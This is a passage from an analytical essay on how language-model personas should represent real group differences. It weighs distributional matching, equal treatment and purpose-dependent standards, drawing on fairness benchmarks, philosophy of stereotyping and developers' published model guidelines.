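On the first view, personas should differ from one another exactly as much as real people do. Argyle and colleagues' algorithmic fidelity is an early version of this standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30% of Yemenis have little trust in science, then 30% of Yemeni personas should too. Because the standard covers both the average answer and the spread of answers, it rules out flattening and both kinds of caricature.

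The case for matching a group's real views is that any departure from them misinforms the people who rely on the simulation. For example, a politician who trusted the models that almost erased the gap between Black and White Americans' views on inequality would wrongly conclude that the two groups agree.

Real distributions of opinion, however, contain prejudice. If 15% of a group hold a hostile view of their neighbours, a faithful simulation expresses that view 15% of the time. A researcher who studies prejudice needs this, but few people want it from a homework assistant. The standard also applies to many answers taken together, while a user usually reads only one. If a tenth of a population believes that a useless remedy works, a model that drew its medical advice from that population's beliefs would recommend the remedy to a tenth of its users.

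Someone also has to choose which population the persona represents. Yemenis in Sana'a and Yemeni Americans in Michigan may answer differently, and a persona described only as "a Yemeni" could be either.

### Treating groups alike

The second answer is that changing the group in a prompt should leave the output unchanged. Most fairness tests assume this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 by ignoring group differences. One of these, DiscrimEval, measures whether a model's chance of approving a loan, for example, changes with the applicant's age, gender or race.

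This standard is sensible for loans and jobs. It protects applicants from a model's false beliefs about their group, and also from accurate beliefs that would count against them as individuals. It is also easy to test, by swapping the group and comparing the outputs. Wang, Phan and colleagues suspect that it is popular partly for this reason, and partly because it lets researchers set aside history and social context.

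The best-known failure of a related approach came in February 2024, after Google had tuned the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how users got unrequested pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis, and how Google suspended the service. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained at the time that the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range. A picture of "a doctor" can reasonably show almost anyone, but a picture of German soldiers in 1943 has to fit the historical record.

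Text models made similar mistakes. In examples that Wang, Phan and colleagues collected, Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

### Letting the purpose decide

Wang, Phan and colleagues defend a third answer. They argue that a model should recognise group differences where they matter and ignore them elsewhere, and they begin by separating three kinds of question.

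A descriptive question, such as which of two countries has the higher percentage of Christians, has a factual answer. The answer to a normative question, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, depends on values. A correlation question leaves open whether the user wants a descriptive or a normative answer. For example, nothing in the prompt "The woman worked as" indicates whether the model should complete it with the jobs women have or the jobs they would have in a fairer world.

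Many persona prompts are correlation questions in this sense. The prompt "You are a Yemeni. How much do you trust science?" could come from a pollster, a novelist or a teacher collecting examples of stereotypes, and each would want a different kind of answer.

The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One of the legal questions concerns a shop that bans employees from wearing headwear. The shop can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab, so a model that ignored religion would get the question wrong.

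They score models in two ways. Let *A* be the number of questions on which a model correctly picks out one group, out of about 1,000 where it should. Let *F* be the number on which it picks out a group when it should treat both the same. Then

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

Both scores are 1 for a perfect model and about a third for random guessing. They need to be read together, because a model that always claimed a difference, and got the group right whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

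The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored a nearly perfect 0.95 or higher on two established fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness. The researchers think difference awareness depends more on how developers train a model to behave than on its general ability.

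They also tested three of the larger models with four prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, one of which told the model that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum, where the researchers suspect the prompts made models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups. The drop was larger on the normative questions, which is partly what one would expect from a model that follows instructions. The errors on factual questions are more worrying. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

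Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised their difference awareness but lowered their contextual awareness. A single instruction is therefore unlikely to work for every question.

These results are good evidence that a model can score well on a standard bias test and still make factual errors about groups, but they are weaker evidence about personas. The questions are multiple choice and test whether a model knows that a difference exists, not how large it is, so a model that tripled every real difference could still get full marks. The answers counted as correct on the normative questions are also open to dispute. One set covers which groups deserve extra efforts to increase their numbers in an occupation, and many people would reject the researchers' answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share rather than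 average over all eight.

One suggested guide to when groups should be treated differently is John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. It could help with decisions about jobs or university places, but it is little help with a simulated survey, where nobody gains from a wrong answer.

One recommendation for correlation questions is to leave the choice to the user. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation program that gives only one English version of "o bir doktor" has to guess the doctor's sex. Google's translation program offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

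Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, apply the same idea to pictures. Before their system generates images of, for instance, doctors, the user chooses a target mix of people. The target can be equal shares for all groups, the real shares in a country or the world, or a mix of the user's own. A language model looks up the statistics, cites its sources and writes a separate prompt for each group in the right proportions. If it finds no reliable figures, as with "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares unless the user has chosen something else. The error is then

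Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of images that show group *i* and *q*ᵢ is its target share. A model can therefore do well against one target and badly against another with exactly the same pictures.

Nizam and Davis's system makes the choice of target visible so that other people can object to it. They don't claim to know the right target, and they acknowledge that the system could also help someone produce a deliberately biased set of images.

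The purpose view also has a weakness, because a model often can't tell what a request is for. Someone who asks for a "typical" Yemeni's opinions could want them for research or for ridicule. A rule that depends on context is also harder to test, and harder for users to predict, than one that treats everyone the same.

### Whether accuracy and fairness conflict

Huang and colleagues also argue that what a model should express depends on the kind of question. They add a proof that accuracy and fairness limit each other, though it rules out much less than it seems to.

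Huang and colleagues test models with 19 statistics about Americans, such as unemployment and life expectancy. In objective queries, they ask which sex or race has the highest or lowest figure, and the model should give the correct answer. In subjective queries, they describe four random people by name, age, sex and race, and ask the model to choose one. For example, a supermarket guard has to decide which of the four is least likely to have been involved in a recent theft. Huang and colleagues want the model to answer subjective queries at random.

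Accuracy is the share of correct answers. One measure of fairness is the entropy score, which shows how evenly a model spreads its answers over the groups:

entropy score = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log *k*

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that name group *j* and *k* is the number of groups. The score is 1 if the model names all groups equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. Suppose a model is right a fraction *a* of the time. Its answers are most even if it spreads its mistakes equally over the other groups, so the highest possible entropy score is

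[−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With four racial groups and an accuracy of 70%, the limit is 0.68. At 100% accuracy it is zero.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the same question has one right answer and that an even spread of answers would be fair, and nobody wants both from one question. If Asian Americans have the highest life expectancy, a model that names each race a quarter of the time is wrong three times out of four. A model can still be accurate on objective questions and even-handed on subjective ones, and the models in the study came close to doing both for gender. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective questions about gender correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. It was also even-handed on the subjective questions about race, but it answered only 54.6% of the objective ones correctly.

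Getting facts wrong does not make a model fair either. The image generator Midjourney matched the correct sex in 48.9% of its pictures for objective queries, about the same as guessing. At that accuracy, its entropy score could have been almost 1, but it was 0.64.

The fairness score that Huang and colleagues report is not the entropy score alone. It also includes a measure of how similar the model's answers are when it has to name the highest group and when it has to name the lowest. If *E* is the entropy score and *D* is this similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of answers match exactly, then

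fairness = *E* + *D* − *ED*

A model that answered "male" to everything would have an *E* of 0 and a *D* of 1, so it would be perfectly fair by this measure. That makes some sense if men appear equally often as the best and the worst. But a high fairness score doesn't guarantee variety, and the proof covers only the entropy score.

One version of the subjective queries begins "Assume you are a" followed by a race and sex. These personas had a fairly small effect. When the question was about something favourable, models chose a person of their assigned race 29 to 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Putting the real statistics in the prompt had a larger effect. It raised GPT-4o's agreement with the statistics on race from 30% to 47%.

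Huang and colleagues count the second result as a cognitive error. It may not be an error in probability, because the model knows almost nothing else about the four people. The objection to applying group statistics to a suspected shoplifter has to be moral.

### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

Rima Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) is a philosophical defence of that objection. Suppose a waiter has seen accurate figures showing that Black diners tip less on average, believes for that reason that a Black diner will leave a poor tip, and turns out to be right. The usual complaints about racist beliefs, that they are false or irrational, don't apply here, but Basu argues that the belief can still wrong the diner. People care about what others believe of them as well as how others act, and a society shaped by racism can produce evidence that supports racist beliefs. On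 this view, beliefs are subject to moral norms as well as norms of evidence.

Other philosophers reply that evidence alone can explain much of what is wrong here. Georgi Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) discusses someone who sees a woman at a firm and concludes that she is probably an administrative assistant, because most women there are. Gardiner argues that we can explain the moral faults of such beliefs without claiming that moral considerations change how much evidence a belief needs, partly by looking at the believer's wider understanding of the world. Someone who knows the share of women in each job, and why so few women hold some of those jobs, will treat the same figure differently from someone who thinks women are suited to assisting.

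Basu's argument is about beliefs about individuals, so it does not count against reporting an average or simulating a survey. It is more relevant to a chatbot that stores a guess about its user. It is unclear whether software can wrong someone by "believing" something, but even if it can't, the user could object to advice based on the guess.

Tamar Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) describes what people lose by refusing to use group statistics. Gendler begins with the historian John Hope Franklin, who gave a dinner at a Washington club the evening before receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club handed Franklin her coat check and told him to bring her coat. The mistake was insulting, but most of the Black people she had seen at such clubs may well have been staff. Gendler argues that anyone living in a society structured by race faces an unpleasant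 choice. They can fail to take in some facts about how groups differ, or take them in and work to control the associations that result.

Gendler cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people set home insurance prices. Many were willing to charge more in areas with a higher fire risk until they learned that those areas were mostly Black. They then ignored the fire risk, which made their prices less accurate, but charging more would have made Black residents pay for a risk that past discrimination had probably helped to create.

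Alex Madva replies in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* (2016) that the problem is how easily knowledge of stereotypes comes to mind, rather than the knowledge itself. A fair person can know the facts and think of them only when they are relevant. This is difficult for people but may be easier to arrange in a model. GPT-4o's answers about gender in Huang and colleagues' test are close to Madva's ideal, because the model knew the statistics and hardly used them on individuals. But its accuracy on the subjective queries rose from 54% to 64% when the statistics were in the prompt, which suggests that making a fact prominent affects models much as Madva expects it to affect people.

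Sarah-Jane Leslie argues in *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) that generic statements, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", express a very basic way of generalising that needs little statistical support when the trait is dangerous. People agree with that statement although very few mosquitoes carry the virus. In much the same way, they may form beliefs about a whole ethnic or religious group from the violence of a few members.

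A generic statement can also mislead when the average is right. If women score half a standard deviation higher than men on a measure of caring, a randomly chosen man will score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 36 times in 100. "Women are caring" leaves out this overlap and suggests that caring is part of women's nature. In a 2012 experiment by Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek, adults and four-year-olds who heard generic statements about an invented group, the Zarpies, came to think its members shared an underlying nature, although the Zarpies differed in race, sex and age.

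Jennifer Saul replies in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017) that there is not yet good reason to single out generics as especially harmful, and that they can be useful. For example, the generic "women earn less than men" helps people talk about an injustice. "Most women are caring" is also not obviously less harmful than "women are caring". Saul's argument is a good reason not to ban generics from a model's answers. Leslie's advice about numbers still holds, because an average given with the overlap between groups contains information that neither phrase does.

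### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, and that a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

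The part of OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to stereotypes is a new subsection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as saying that a model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. A model that inferred a Yemeni user's opinions from her nationality would probably be overgeneralising. OpenAI also warns models not to treat a prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision the person has already made, which would apply to predictions from group averages too.

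Under the same guidance, models should also, where possible, work what they know about the user into their answers silently or naturally. This avoids awkward remarks such as "since you are Black", but it could cause trouble, because a user who receives a silently adjusted list has no good way to find out whether their race influenced it. Kantharuban and colleagues found that models gave unreliable answers when asked about this.

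Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec had a general rule called "Uphold fairness". It told models to treat similar cases similarly and not to discriminate by protected traits when everything else is equal. People disagree about when everything else is equal, and the rule doesn't settle that. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) says some rules are guidelines, which a request can override without mentioning them. For example, the model may swear if a user wants it to talk like a realistic pirate. A request for a persona could relax other defaults of this kind, but not the fixed rules at the top of the hierarchy. OpenAI also promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that these top-level commitments are unchanged.

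Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Anthropic's honesty standard applies to sincere assertions, which don't include role-play lines that both sides know don't express Claude's own views, so a persona can express opinions that Claude would not defend. Companies that build on Claude may give it a persona but may not use it to discriminate illegally against users. Anthropic also wants Claude to state clear empirical findings plainly even when they are unwelcome, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

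Under both companies' rules, what a model should express generally depends on the purpose. But none of these rules specifies how closely a simulated group should match a real one in its average or its variety, so a caricature in a role-play could satisfy them as easily as an accurate portrait. OpenAI also cautions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this to argue that only use will show how well the models follow the Spec.

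### One difference in four uses

The table compares what the three answers imply for one group difference in four kinds of task. Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, by 0.51 standard deviations on average, and the distributions of the two groups' responses overlap by about 80%.

| Use | Match the distribution | Treat groups alike | Let the purpose decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated survey | A gap of 0.51 and a realistic spread | No gap | A gap of 0.51 and a realistic spread |
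| Factual question | Yemenis are higher on average, with a large overlap | No difference, which is false | Yemenis are higher on average, with a large overlap |
| Fictional character | Characters vary as real people do | Nationality has no effect on trust | Whatever the story needs |
| Advice to a Yemeni user | Unclear | The same evidence as for anyone else | The same evidence, unless the user's own needs differ |

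In a simulated survey, treating groups alike defeats the purpose of asking about them. Few supporters of equal treatment would insist on it here, since they mostly had decisions such as hiring in mind. But training a model to do well on their benchmarks could also shrink the group differences it expresses in surveys. Wang, Phan and colleagues used debiasing prompts to show that this can happen with factual questions, though nobody has shown that it explains the flattening in persona studies.

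If a user asks whether Yemenis trust science more than Americans do, the model should say yes, on average. Leslie's work suggests phrasing this as "a randomly chosen Yemeni will report more trust than a randomly chosen American about 64 times in 100," which is accurate and hard to misread, rather than "Yemenis trust science," which would be misleading. A good answer would also mention the doubts about comparing self-reports between countries.

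The three answers are hardest to tell apart from a single output when that output is fiction. A Yemeni shopkeeper who distrusts doctors fits all three, because many real Yemenis distrust doctors and a writer may want such a character. The difference appears only over many stories. A model that made nearly every Yemeni character devout and suspicious of science would fail the first two standards, and would also fail most writers who hadn't asked for such characters. Matching the real distribution is a reasonable default when the user gives no details, but it's a poor rule when a writer wants an unusual character or satire, which exaggerates on purpose.

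For advice, matching the distribution has no obvious meaning, since the user wants the right answer rather than a typical one. The closest equivalent would be to tailor the advice to the average Yemeni. For example, a health chatbot might give less evidence to users it expects to be more trusting than the midpoint between the Yemeni and American averages. If it judged by nationality, it would give about 40% of Yemenis less evidence than they wanted and about 40% of Americans more than they needed. It could avoid both mistakes by asking, "Would you like to see the studies?"

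Treating groups alike and letting the purpose decide therefore give the same advice about trust in science. They differ when a group difference affects what is good for the user. Nearly all Yemenis are Muslim, and many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, which can affect when they should take a medicine. A chatbot that ignored this could give a fasting patient bad advice, but one that assumed every Yemeni user was fasting would sometimes be wrong. The chatbot could also tell every patient to ask a doctor about the timing if they fast, which satisfies both views without guessing about the user.

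A single project may need more than one of these standards. Suppose a company tests its health chatbot on simulated Yemeni patients before releasing it, and uses the same model for both roles. The simulated patients should differ from American ones as much as real patients do, or the test will miss problems that real patients would have. But the chatbot should not infer from a patient's nationality that they trust science.
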